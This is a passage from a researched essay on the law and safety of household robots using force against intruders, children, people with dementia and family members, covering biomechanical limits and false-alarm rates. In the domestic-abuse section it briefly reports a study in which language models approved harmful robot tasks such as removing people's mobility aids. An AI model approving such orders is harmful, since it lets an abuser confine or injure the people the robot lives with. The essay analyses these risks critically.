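In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a robot follows a tired person home at night, keeping what its software treats as a polite distance, then speeds up to pass. The person may reasonably feel hunted, even though the robot has done nothing aggressive. In an American case they discuss, a man who had kicked someone regained his right of self-defence by stepping back, because people understand that as withdrawing from a fight. Robots have no equally familiar way to signal withdrawal. Copying human manners may not help, since one experiment found that people trusted robots more when the robots approached quickly, but trusted other humans more when they approached slowly.

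If the robot threatens only belongings, the defender must compare their value with the robot's. *Self-defense against overflying drones*, Froomkin and Colangelo's Volokh Conspiracy summary of an earlier draft, explains that a person generally may not do more damage than the threatened property is worth. A guest could not smash a $20,000 humanoid to save a vase. People can rarely judge a robot's price in an emergency, and the two lawyers worry that manufacturers might make robots look expensive to discourage attacks.

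They would also allow considerable force against robots that appear to be spying, partly because a drone may be gone before its victim can get help from a court. This argument is weaker for a household robot, since a guest who notices its camera can usually leave or ask the owner to switch it off.

Hörnle notes that it is uncertain in German law whether an "unlawful attack" requires a human attacker. If it does, someone threatened by a robot acting on its own may have to rely on a necessity defence, which weighs the harms on both sides, while someone threatened by a teleoperated robot could use the broader right of self-defence. The person threatened may be unable to tell whether a human is controlling the robot.

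A burglar generally has no right to break a robot that is lawfully blocking the way, because nobody may fight off lawful force. But if the guest in the kitchen lets go of the brother and backs away, and the robot keeps hitting the guest, he may defend himself, even by destroying the robot. The robot must not hit back to save itself. Zhu and colleagues want robotics companies to tell the public that in any such conflict the person's physical safety comes first, even if the robot is destroyed.

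## What may a robot do to an intruder short of deadly force?

A robot that may not hit back can still respond to an intruder in many other ways. Suppose a man climbs through a kitchen window while the owner is out and puts a laptop in his bag. The robot could film him, speak to him, sound an alarm, block his way, lock a door, fill the room with fog, spray him with dye or pepper, give him an electric shock, push him or grip his arm. He threatens nobody, so only the law on protecting property can justify what the robot does to him.

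Hawaii's device clause probably applies to the robot too. It rules out deadly devices and requires each measure to be reasonable. Each measure must also be either customary or one that the owner takes care to tell probable intruders about. In the Hawaii State Legislature's wording, the reasonableness condition mentions only protecting property "from entry or trespass", so it fits a robot that keeps the man out of the study better than one that follows him down the drive to get the laptop back.

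### Cameras, speech and alarms

Filming an intruder and calling the police involve no force, so they don't need the legal justification that force does. When Bigda wrote about Knightscope's patrol robots, they could only observe, report and speak. The company's chief executive said they could read 300 number plates a minute and check them against a database. In *Are Booby Traps a Good Idea in Real Life?*, Yona recommends that homeowners use locks, cameras, fences and signs instead of traps. Privacy law still applies to the cameras. In England, for example, owners who film the street or a neighbour's garden have to comply with data protection law.

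Turning on the lights is customary and harmless, but aiming a strobe at an intruder's eyes is unusual and could trigger a seizure or make him miss a step.

Hawaii normally requires a request to stop before any force, so the robot should begin by asking the intruder to stop. It could add that the police are coming and that he can still leave through the open window. Threats are riskier because, in English law, making someone fear immediate unlawful force is an assault even if nobody touches them. A robot should therefore not threaten to break the man's arm to protect a laptop.

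Burglar alarms are so familiar that an owner hardly needs to give notice of one, but their volume and duration must still be reasonable. An intruder can walk away from a siren on a wall, but a robot could follow him with one at arm's length and damage his hearing. English councils can silence an intruder alarm that has sounded continuously for more than 20 minutes.

### Doorways and locks

A robot standing still in a doorway blocks the way much as a closed door does. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask how a stationary robot can remain safe if a person suddenly runs into it. If the robot was in plain sight, its owner can fairly blame the person who ran into it. The owner's position is weaker if the room was dark or the robot stepped into the person's path at the last moment.

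It also matters where the robot stands. In the doorway to the hall, it keeps the man out of the rest of the house but lets him leave by the window he came in through, whereas in front of the window it may trap him. An English court drew this distinction in *Bird v Jones* (1845), after a company had closed off part of Hammersmith Bridge for people watching a boat race. The court held that a man who was stopped from walking through, but was free to turn back, had not been imprisoned.

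The same is true of locks. Locking the study door against a burglar is among the most customary home security measures, but locking every exit confines him, which is subject to stricter rules.

### Fog and marking sprays

Security fog machines heat a mixture of glycol and water to fill a room with dense white fog, so that a thief cannot see what to take. Verisure, a large European alarm company, sells one called ZeroVision for homes and shops. Its alarm centre staff release the fog remotely after checking that there is a break-in, so a person decides whether to use it. The European standard EN 50131-8 covers such systems.

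The fog does little harm in normal use, but people who can't see, including residents trying to get out, may fall downstairs or walk into broken glass. Fog also blocks the robot's cameras, so a robot that releases it should stop moving about. Using fog with the exits locked would be hard to call reasonable, because the intruder could not obey an order to leave. Fog is much less familiar in American homes than in some European shops, so an American homeowner should put up a sign.

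Marking sprays coat an intruder with a coded liquid that shows up under ultraviolet light, so that police can later link them to the break-in. The British company SelectaDNA sells one. Spraying someone with a fine mist is a very slight use of force, but Hawaii permits force to prevent a theft, and the spray mainly helps to solve one afterwards. The owner would have to argue that the prospect of being marked drives burglars away, which again depends on telling them about the spray.

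How a robot delivers dye to an intruder matters more than the dye itself. In 2024 the Slovenian company OZ-IT presented PaintCam, a security camera that can fire paintballs or tear gas at intruders. A paintball can permanently blind an eye, which is a serious bodily injury. A launcher that may hit people in the face could therefore fail the first condition of the device clause, and a warning sign would not change that.

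### Pepper spray and electric shocks

In England a household robot may not carry pepper spray, because the Firearms Act 1968 prohibits weapons designed to discharge a noxious liquid or gas. The House of Lords held in 1988 that the ban also covers stun guns. German shops sell pepper spray as an animal repellent, but a person may still use it in self-defence.

Most American adults may carry pepper spray, but some uses of it are illegal. California makes it a crime to use tear gas except in self-defence, and its definition of tear gas is broad enough to include pepper spray. Spraying an intruder to save a laptop would therefore be a crime there, even though he would probably recover within hours. The robot's owner would have a much better case for using the spray if the intruder attacked a resident. Even then, spray used in a small room would also reach the resident, who may have asthma.

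Electric fences are the closest lawful precedent for a robot that gives shocks. California allows electrified security fences on some property, with limits on each pulse and warning signs along the fence. But a fence shocks only people who touch it, and they can avoid a second shock by staying away, whereas a robot would approach people to shock them. Using a robot this way is not customary, and it is hard to call reasonable when only property is at stake, because someone who loses control of their muscles may fall and hit their head. Some places also ban arming robots under any circumstances.

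### Locking someone in

Confinement can protect property without hurting anyone, but holding a person without a legal ground is false imprisonment, which is a tort and often a crime. Hawaii's section 703-306(5) treats confinement as a form of protective force. The owner must take "all reasonable measures" to end it once they learn that the person can be released without endangering the property, unless the person has been arrested on a charge of crime.

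Suppose the robot locks the kitchen while the man has the laptop in his bag. The confinement may be lawful because it prevents the theft. If he puts the laptop on the table, asks to leave, and isn't likely to grab something else on the way out, letting him go no longer endangers the property, and the robot should unlock the door. Under this subsection, the owner can't keep him there just to hold him for the police.

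The duty to release depends on what the owner knows, but an owner on a plane may not know that the robot saw the laptop on the table an hour ago. An owner who sets up a robot to lock people in but not to let them out has arguably failed to take all reasonable measures. The robot should be able to end the confinement by itself, even if only a person may start it.

To hold the man for the police, someone needs a power of arrest. Many legal systems give ordinary people a limited one, usually called citizen's arrest:

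- In England, people may arrest someone they reasonably suspect is committing an indictable offence, such as burglary or theft. The arrest must seem necessary, for instance to stop the suspect getting away, and it must not seem practicable for a police officer to make it.
- In Germany, anyone may hold a person caught in the act who is likely to flee or whose identity they cannot establish at once. The power covers a firm hold but not serious injury.
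- In California, people may arrest someone for an offence committed in their presence, or for a felony that really took place if they have good reason to suspect that person. They must hand the suspect to the police or a magistrate without unnecessary delay.

Georgia repealed most of its citizen's arrest law in 2021, after a prosecutor cited it to defend the men who killed Ahmaud Arbery, a jogger.

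The law gives these powers to people, so the argument that a human must authorise the force is more convincing for arrest. Bigda expected customers to want robots that detain suspects. An owner or teleoperator who sees the burglar on camera could perhaps arrest him by using the robot's loudspeaker and door locks, although a Californian court would have to decide whether watching from another city counts as "presence". If everyone is asleep, nobody has decided to arrest anyone, and the owner has only the narrower right to confine someone to protect property.

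Detaining someone by mistake can also lead to liability. In a 1992 English case, members of the public tried to arrest a man for stealing a chocolate bar. A jury acquitted him of the theft, and the Court of Appeal held that the arrest had therefore been unlawful, because nobody had committed the offence. The law gives more protection to a person who makes an arrest on suspicion that an offence is still going on. But if a robot locks in a neighbour who came to feed the cat, its owner could still be liable for the whole time the neighbour is confined.

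If a robot may lawfully lock an intruder in, the intruder must also be safe there. In factories, people trapped by a robot must always be able to free themselves, according to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. A burglar who is deliberately locked in cannot do so, so the robot should call the police as it locks the door, watch for smoke or a collapse, and leave the door unlocked if the power or the network fails. It also needs protection against hackers, who could otherwise use it to imprison the owner.

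### How hard is a push?

A push from a robot can be harder than it sounds, because people picture a person doing it. Unitree's H2 weighs about 70 kg. If it walks into an intruder at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, it carries 70 × 1.5 = 105 kg·m/s of momentum. If his body stops it in a tenth of a second, the average force between them is 105 ÷ 0.1 = 1,050 newtons, about the weight of 107 kg. The force rises and falls during the collision, and if his body gives way like a spring, it peaks at about 1.57 times the average, or 1,650 newtons.

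The tenth of a second is an assumption, but a different calculation gives forces of similar size. Zanella and colleagues derive the model behind the usual safety limits, which treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The peak force is

F = v × √(k × m), where m = (robot's mass × person's mass) ÷ (robot's mass + person's mass).

Here v is the impact speed and k is the stiffness of the body at the point of contact. DGUV uses a spring of 25 newtons per millimetre to represent the chest. For a 75 kg man who is free to move backwards, m is about 36 kg and the peak force is about 1,430 newtons. If he has his back to a wall, m is the robot's full 70 kg and the peak force rises to about 1,980 newtons.

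A humanoid rarely hits anyone with its full weight, because its joints give way and it may touch the intruder only with an arm. But even with half the robot's mass in the formula, the force on an intruder who is free to move is still about 1,160 newtons.

The best-known limits for comparison come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016 for people who work beside industrial robots. It separates sustained contact, such as being squeezed against a table, from impacts lasting less than half a second. These are some of its limits, as DGUV lists them:

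| Part of the body | Sustained force (newtons) | Brief impact (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | not allowed |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 440 |

An average of 1,050 newtons is almost four times the 280-newton limit for a brief blow to the chest, and more than twice the highest limit for any part of the body. In the spring model, the 70 kg robot could meet a freely standing man at no more than about 0.3 metres per second to stay within the chest limit. If it could pin him against a wall, the lower limit of 140 newtons is safer to use, and the robot could then move at only about 0.1 metres per second, slowly enough for him to walk round it.

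Besides changing the robot's speed, a designer can add padding and broaden the contact surface. Both spread the force, so a push with a soft forearm hurts less than the same push with metal knuckles. The specification therefore limits pressure as well as force, and a robot must stay within both limits.

### What the safety limits do and don't permit

Zanella and colleagues found that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robot systems, keeps these limits unchanged. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) attributes this change to the fact that safety depends on the whole task, not on the robot alone. For example, a robot that can safely hand someone a screwdriver may not be safe when it blocks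 their way.

But these limits were not written for struggles with intruders, or for homes. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of the companion standard for the robots themselves excludes law-enforcement robots, service robots that deal with the public, and consumer products for the home.

Staying within the limits therefore doesn't make force lawful. They cover accidental contact during ordinary work, and *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that the specification treats any unintended contact as a hazard and allows no injury, however slight. Holding the man's wrist with 100 newtons would stay within the limit for the lower arm, but it would still be force against his will and need a justification. A push above the limits is not automatically deadly force, because the limits are set where pain or slight injury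 begins, far below the force that would break a rib.

The limits are also less protective than they may seem. The pressure limits come from tests on 100 adults, in which researchers recorded the pressure at which pain began. DGUV notes that each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three in four participants had begun to feel pain at or below it.

The standard for home robots gives even less guidance on collisions. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), known as ISO 13482, covers robot servants and robots that help people move. According to its summary, no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts existed when it was published. It also excludes "military or public force application robots". That exclusion may not cover a private bodyguard robot, which is neither military nor obviously public,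 but the standard was written with care robots in mind.

In June 2026 ISO still listed the replacement standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, as a final draft awaiting approval, though the testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026". In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises the revision for setting no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from how people and robots react to each other. The contents list of a 2024 ISO draft includes sections on verifying robots' autonomous decisions and an example of a braking test, so the magazine's introduction seems to go too far in suggesting that the revision proposes no testing methods at all. Lee's narrower criticism matters more for a robot facing an intruder, because a frightened person's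 next move depends on what the robot just did.

### Falls, stairs and frail people

The fall after a collision is often more dangerous than the collision itself. DGUV requires that a robot not knock a worker over, even with a blow soft enough to meet the other limits. In the spring model, the 75 kg man is moving backwards at about 0.7 metres per second when the force on him peaks. On a carpet he would probably take a step and recover, but at the top of a staircase he might miss his footing and fall.

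Even a push that looks mild can be deadly force, because the legal definition depends on the risk that the person using force knows about. A push that is non-deadly in the hall might be deadly at the top of the stairs, where it creates a substantial risk of a broken neck. A robot that has mapped the house will have recorded the stairs, so an owner who let it push people there would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Stone floors, glass tables and open windows raise the same problem.

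The person in the kitchen may also be much easier to hurt than the man in the example. A 20 kg child hit by the same robot would be moving at about 1.2 metres per second at the peak of the collision, because a lighter body picks up more speed. A robot arm at the height of a man's chest may also hit a child in the face, where the specification allows no impact.

A fall that bruises a healthy adult can break an old person's hip, and losing the use of a leg for a long time is a serious bodily injury. The volunteers in the pain tests were healthy adults, but Lee points out in IEEE Spectrum that elderly people, children and visitors are the normal case in homes. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) accordingly treats the permissible contact force as dependent on the person, the task and the conditions of contact. A robot that can't tell whether someone is a 25-year-old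 burglar or a confused 85-year-old neighbour should move as if the person were the neighbour.

The robot can also fall, because any force it applies to the man pushes back equally on the robot. A 70 kg humanoid balancing on two legs may topple onto him. Cutting the power, the usual way to stop a malfunctioning machine, can make this kind of robot collapse. ISO is working on *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which deals with machines that must keep themselves upright, but in June 2026 it was only a committee draft, and it covers only industrial robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

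### Taking hold of someone

A grip can be safer than a push because the robot can close its hand slowly and stop. Designers can start from the limit of 160 newtons, roughly the weight of 16 kg, for sustained pressure on the lower arm. But a frightened intruder will twist and throw his weight backwards, and the strain on his arm may then come mostly from his own movement, so the grip should slip before the strain is enough to break his arm. The robot also needs to let go if he falls, and it should never hold anyone by the neck, where even moderate pressure can kill if it lasts.

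A determined burglar can break free of a grip that slips before it injures him. That is acceptable when only property is at stake, since the robot has filmed his face and called the police. If he were heading for a child's bedroom, the broader rules on defending people would apply, and the robot could lawfully grip him harder.

Pushing and gripping are also far from customary for a household device. An owner who wants a robot to do either should post signs where burglars are likely to come in, including at the back of the house, warning that the robot may take hold of people. Even then, the robot in the kitchen can take the milder option of asking the man to put the laptop down and, if he refuses, taking hold of the bag.

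## May a robot hold back the people it lives with?

The people a household robot lives with can come to harm even if no burglar ever breaks in. A toddler may run for the road, a father with dementia may open the front door at three in the morning, a resident may attempt suicide, or two relatives may start hitting each other. Only the relatives are attacking anyone, so the law of self-defence does not justify holding back the toddler, the father or the suicidal resident. Other rules do, but lawmakers wrote them for parents, carers and rescuers.

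### A toddler running for the road

Parents may use force on their children that would be assault if used on a stranger. Section 3.08 of the Model Penal Code allows a parent to use force to safeguard or promote a child's welfare if it is not designed to cause, or known to create a substantial risk of, death, serious bodily injury, disfigurement, extreme pain or mental distress, or gross degradation. Pennsylvania has a similar rule in section 509 of its criminal code. Pulling a toddler back from the kerb is well within those limits, even if it leaves a bruise.

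A babysitter may do the same, because Pennsylvania extends the permission to "a person acting at the request of" a parent. The Maine Legislature's *Physical force by persons with special responsibilities* covers a person to whom a parent has "expressly delegated" permission, and the New York State Senate's *Justification; use of physical force generally* covers anyone "entrusted with the care and supervision" of a person under 21. All three statutes refer to a person, so a robot cannot receive the permission as a babysitter does, though a teleoperator can if a parent asks them to mind the child.

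A parent may not need to delegate anything, though. Someone who fits a stair gate or straps a child into a pushchair is using their own permission through an object, and a robot could be another such object. Pennsylvania's law requires the force to serve the child's welfare, but it does not require anyone to believe at that moment that force is immediately necessary, so it may cover a parent who set up the robot earlier and is now in the shower. But a robot, unlike a babysitter, has no adult judgement of its own, so the parent has to consider in advance how it will take hold of the child. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Use of force by persons with special responsibility* requires "due regard for the age and size of the minor". A tug on the hand that is harmless to a ten-year-old can partly dislocate a toddler's elbow.

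If the toddler is a neighbour's, nobody has asked the robot's owner to look after the child, so the owner would need the general defence of necessity in section 503. It covers conduct that a person reasonably believes necessary to avoid a greater harm, and a sore arm is a lesser harm than a car accident. But this defence does depend on someone's belief, and it is weaker for owners who carelessly caused the emergency, for instance by having the robot leave the gate open.

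Pennsylvania's permission for parents to use force also covers punishment. There is no good reason to extend that part to a robot, since punishment can always wait for the parent. German parents have no right to hit their children.

A robot may also be too slow to help. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a demonstration in which software predicts that a person is heading for a dangerous spot and suggests points where a robot could intercept them. If the road is six metres from the front door and the toddler runs at two metres per second, the child reaches it in three seconds. A robot walking at a brisk human pace covers about 4.5 metres in that time, so it must start at least 1.5 metres closer to the road than the child. If it runs, it may hit the child as hard as Unitree's robot hit the dummy it was supposed to rescue. Closing the gate beforehand is safer. *Estimating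 the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) finds that no existing system comes close to the abilities of a true robot nanny, so a parent should not rely on a robot as a toddler's only guard.

### When an adult says no

Adults who understand a risk may generally take it, and a kind motive does not make it lawful to hold them back against their will. A robot may warn an 80-year-old not to climb a ladder, offer to climb it instead or refuse to fetch it, but it may not hold them back by the belt.

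A robot that refuses to help is not using force. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) imagines a care-home resident who asks a robot for a bag that may contain cigarettes. It proposes that a robot that refuses such a request should explain why and, if possible, suggest something else. Taking a lit cigarette out of the resident's hand, however, would be force.

A person who doesn't know about a danger has not chosen to face it. In 1859, John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that anyone could seize the man, because he does not want to fall into the river. Similarly, a robot could pull back a woman in headphones who is about to step in front of a van, but it must let go once she has seen the van.

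### A father at the front door

In English law, a person diagnosed with dementia keeps the right to refuse unless they lack the capacity to make the particular decision when it arises. Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects carers who reasonably believe that someone lacks capacity and that they are acting in that person's best interests. Those carers are in the same legal position as if the person had validly consented, but they can still be liable for negligence.

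Section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* adds two conditions for restraint. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and it must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. Restraint includes restricting someone's movement whether or not they resist, so a robot that blocks the door restrains the father without touching him. The explanatory notes to the Act add that carers must use the minimum restraint and reduce it as the risk falls.

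Blocking the door for a few minutes is probably proportionate if the father is in pyjamas on a freezing night and the house is beside a main road. It would be much harder to justify on a mild afternoon when he wants to walk to a shop he has used for 40 years. In either case, the robot could bring him a coat and go with him, which restricts him less than keeping him in.

Section 5 requires the carer to have a reasonable belief, and a sleeping daughter has only a general one, formed when she set up the robot. The robot should therefore wake her so that she can decide. Care England's *Care Planning Tool* advises that in an emergency carers may restrain someone, as briefly and as little as possible, until they can assess the person's capacity. That advice is for human carers, but it supports letting a robot restrain someone briefly until a human can make the assessment.

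Pennsylvania restricts force against adults who lack capacity more strictly than force against children. There must be no reasonable alternative to force, and the person using it must not know of a substantial risk of even minor bodily injury, unnecessary pain, mental distress or humiliation. The permission belongs to a guardian or someone similarly responsible, and the statute's paragraph on these adults does not mention people acting at their request. A daughter who is responsible for her father could still argue that the robot is her tool. But she would probably know that being gripped by a machine in the dark would terrify him, and so would fail the condition on mental distress.

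### When restraint becomes detention

Section 6 does not authorise a carer to deprive someone of their liberty, which is more serious than restricting their movement and requires separate legal safeguards. Under the 2014 *Cheshire West* ruling, the test was whether a person was under "continuous supervision and control" and "not free to leave". If a robot watched the father day and night and blocked the door whenever he tried to go out, his situation would almost certainly have met that test.

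The UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) overruled that decision in June. Courts must now look at the whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions and how normal the setting is. People who lack legal capacity can still validly consent to their living arrangements if they are aware enough to show whether they are happy with them. Courts should not infer consent where there is serious doubt. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026) applies the new definition across the UK with immediate effect.

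This makes it easier to keep a contented person safe at home with a robot, but three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. In a passage reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, the court warned that carers can misuse restraint devices and electronic monitoring even in a person's own home.

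A person's objections now matter more. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) discusses a later case about a woman in a care home. The judge described a range of cases, from people who seem settled to people who strongly object, and distinguished the woman's case from the most similar one because she had repeatedly objected to the placement. A robot that blocks the door should therefore record every time the father asks to leave, and someone outside the household should be able to see those records.

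### What restraint does to people

Human carers often restrain people. *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes* reports that carers physically restrain more than half of the nursing home residents who have difficulty with five or six basic daily activities. Carers commonly use restraint to prevent falls, but *The Effectiveness of Educational Training or Multicomponent Programs* reports that the evidence does not support using it for that purpose.

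Restraint can also do serious harm. *Understanding Risks in the Care of People With Dementia*, a review of hospital care, links it to more falls, severe injuries and faster mental decline, as well as fear and humiliation that patients may remember long after they go home. *What factors contribute to the need for physical restraint in institutionalized residents* warns that fractures and deaths are more likely when restrained people struggle, and cites cases of asphyxia.

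Carers tend to restrain frail people, who would fall more often anyway, so restraint may not cause all of these injuries. Most of this research also concerns belts, bedrails and similar equipment, which may stay in place for hours. A robot that stands against the father's bed all night is doing something similar, but holding his sleeve for ten seconds is much milder.

No study appears to have tested what happens when a robot restrains a person with dementia. The nearest evidence comes from voluntary contact. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), 24 people aged 68 to 88 walked a ten-metre path with a robot. Participants reported feeling safer and more trusting when they held its wrist or rested a forearm on its arm than when they walked beside it without contact, although sensors showed slightly more stress than before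 they met the robot. All of them were healthy and had no cognitive impairment, and they could let go whenever they liked. An experimenter was also steering the robot. We therefore can't infer from these results how a confused person would react to a robot that held on to them. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a care-home study, the main fears were that residents would fall or be frightened, even though the robot's job was only to find and accompany them.

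Carers also hold people back without touching them. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) describes distractions, white lies, threats and chairs too deep for a resident to get out of. A robot could use any of these, but some are legally no milder than holding someone's arm. Under section 6, a robot restrains someone if it threatens force to make them do something they resist, or if it uses a chair to restrict their movement.

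### A resident attempting suicide

Pennsylvania's section 508(d), which follows section 3.07(5) of the Model Penal Code, lets anyone use force that they reasonably believe is immediately necessary to stop a person from committing suicide or seriously injuring themselves. It applies whether or not the person has capacity, so it is an important exception to an adult's right to refuse. It does not cover smoking, heavy drinking or skipping medication.

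A resident or teleoperator who sees the attempt can use the robot to intervene. If everyone else is asleep, nobody has the belief the section requires. But a prosecutor would have little reason to charge an owner whose robot had saved someone by moving a dangerous object out of reach. This gap would matter more if the robot injured the person, or if there had been no attempt.

The robot can call the emergency services, wake another resident and talk to the person at the same time, all without using force. Section 508(d) imposes much the same duty to end a confinement as the rules on intruders do. The robot must also let helpers in.

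English law has no equally broad statute. The Mental Capacity Act helps a rescuer who reasonably believes that the person lacks capacity, and a crisis can cause a temporary loss of capacity. Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to a freely chosen death in 2020, but a rescuer who comes across a suicide attempt can rarely know whether the choice was free.

### Two relatives fighting

In a family fight, it may be unclear who needs defending. Section 508(d) also permits force to prevent a crime that threatens bodily injury, so someone could separate two brothers without first working out who started it. The usual limits on defending people still apply. A robot would do best to move between them, because if it held only one brother, the other could hit him while he couldn't defend himself.

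An owner whose robot seriously injured one of the brothers would also have less legal protection than if it had injured someone breaking in. Pennsylvania has a presumption like Florida's for people who use deadly force during a break-in, but it does not apply against a lawful resident.

The robot must also not interfere when a person uses lawful force. For example, a daughter pulling her father back from the road may look as if she is attacking him, and he could be killed if the robot dragged her away.

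### When one resident gives the order

Suppose a man tells the robot that his wife is unwell and must not leave the house. If she has capacity and wants to go, he is ordering false imprisonment, even if he owns the robot and the house. Pennsylvania's definition of unlawful force includes confinement, so she may defend herself against it. She could probably justify breaking the robot if she had no other way out.

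The man may be sincerely worried, or he may be abusing her. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) notes that controlling partners usually present their demands as love, worry or protection, which makes the control harder to recognise. Coercive control has been a crime in England since 2015, as RISE's *What is domestic abuse?* explains. Abusers already use household technology to control their partners. Stylist's *Domestic abuse* retells the account of a doctor in Silicon Valley whose husband controlled the thermostat, the lights and the music. A robot could also follow a victim from room to room, hide her keys and stand in the doorway.

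Winkle and Mulvihill (2024), in *Anticipating the Use of Robots in Domestic Abuse*, classify the ways an abuser could involve a robot, such as using it to watch or hurt a partner, or damaging a robot that the partner cherishes. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether language models would approve 31 harmful tasks for robots. Every model failed, and some responses approved taking away people's mobility aids, which can confine a person as effectively as locking them in. Those models are several generations old, but an order to remove a walking frame is still a useful test because it can sound like a request to tidy up.

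Cooney, Klasén and Alonso-Fernandez (2024), in *Designing Robots to Help Women*, suggest that a robot's sensors could also protect victims by making it harder for an abuser to isolate them or to abuse them without leaving a record. That works only if the abuser can't delete the recordings or use them to spy on the victim.

A woman trying to leave an abusive husband and a father with dementia may both say "Let me out", and the husband has a motive to tell the robot that his wife has dementia. The robot should therefore never rely on one resident's word alone to decide that another lacks capacity. English law presumes that adults have capacity, so a robot that can't tell whether someone does should let them leave unless there is an immediate danger. If it calls someone for advice, it must not call the husband.

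## How often would a robot mistake a harmless person for an attacker?

A robot could mistake a delivery driver for a burglar, or think that a woman who is leaving her husband is a confused patient. How often it would mistake harmless visitors for attackers depends on the quality of its software, and even more on how rare attackers are.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 unfamiliar people who arrive at a home is an attacker, and a robot flags 95% of attackers and 1% of harmless people. Out of 100,000 arrivals, the robot flags 95 of the 100 attackers and 999 of the 99,900 harmless people. Only about 9 in 100 of the people it flags are attackers.

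The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × e),

where b is the base rate (the share of arrivals who are attackers), d is the share of attackers the robot detects and e is the share of harmless people it flags by mistake. Better detection hardly helps. A robot that caught every attacker would raise the result from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the mistakes from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to almost half.

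### How often burglars meet residents

Real attackers are probably much rarer than in this example. *Victimization During Household Burglary* (Catalano 2010), a US Bureau of Justice Statistics report, estimates from a national survey that there were about 3.7 million household burglaries a year from 2003 to 2007. Someone was home during 28% of them. In 26% of those, or 7% of all burglaries, a household member was a victim of violence. Of the violent offenders, 61% were unarmed and 12% had a gun.

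In 2007, there were about 8 burglaries of occupied homes for every 1,000 households, and roughly 2 households in 1,000 faced a violent burglar. If each household has two unfamiliar arrivals a week, which is only a guess, violent burglars make up about 1 arrival in 50,000. At that rate, the robot in the example would flag more than 500 harmless people for every violent burglar. The data are nearly 20 years old, and the estimate leaves out other attackers, such as violent guests. It also counts many burglars who would not have been unfamiliar arrivals, because victims knew the offender in 65% of the violent burglaries.

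An attack is much more likely once someone has broken in while people are at home. If 26% of such burglars become violent, the same robot would be right about 97% of the time when it flagged one as an attacker. But it would be unlikely to keep its error rate at 1%, because a burglar who only wants to steal may also carry a crowbar and move quietly in the dark. If the robot flagged 30% of the non-violent burglars, only about half its flags would be right.

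### How accurate would the robot need to be?

The law doesn't define a reasonable belief as a percentage, so the percentages in the second column of this table are only illustrative. The last two columns show the largest share of harmless people the robot could flag as attackers while its flags are still correct as often as the second column specifies, assuming it detects 95% of attackers.

| Response | Flags that should be right | Tolerable mistakes if 1 arrival in 1,000 is an attacker | Tolerable mistakes if 1 in 50,000 is |
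|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the owner to look at the camera | 1 in 10 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Calling the police | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 53,000 |
| Taking hold of the person | 9 in 10 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 470,000 |
| Force that could seriously injure | 99 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 million |

A robot doesn't need to be especially accurate to turn on a light or say hello, because a mistake does almost no harm. The most forceful responses require such high accuracy that a developer would struggle even to test for it. To show with 95% confidence that a robot wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless people, the developer would need about 300,000 encounters with harmless people without a mistake.

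### Burglar alarms

Police have long answered calls from machines that report intruders, and most have been false alarms. In Pittsburgh, burglar alarms led to nearly 9,100 police calls in 2023. According to CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false*, only 39 produced a police report, and only six involved a real alarm, a break-in or a suspect nearby. In the small town of Atherton, California, officers attended 2,107 residential alarms over 23 months and found all of them false, according to the Town of Atherton's *False Alarm Responses* (2018). A few burglars may have left without a trace before police arrived, but such cases are very unlikely to account for so many alarms.

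A robot with cameras should do much better than a simple motion sensor, which can't tell a burglar from a cat, but extra evidence doesn't always help as much as one would hope. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American research centre, reports 2006 police figures for London and three American cities, where between 80% and 96% of alarms verified by sound were still false. It also cites a 2003 study in which users' mistakes caused about half of all alarm activations. Users of a household robot could make new mistakes of this kind, such as forgetting to tell it that a plumber is coming.

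### Tests with home cameras

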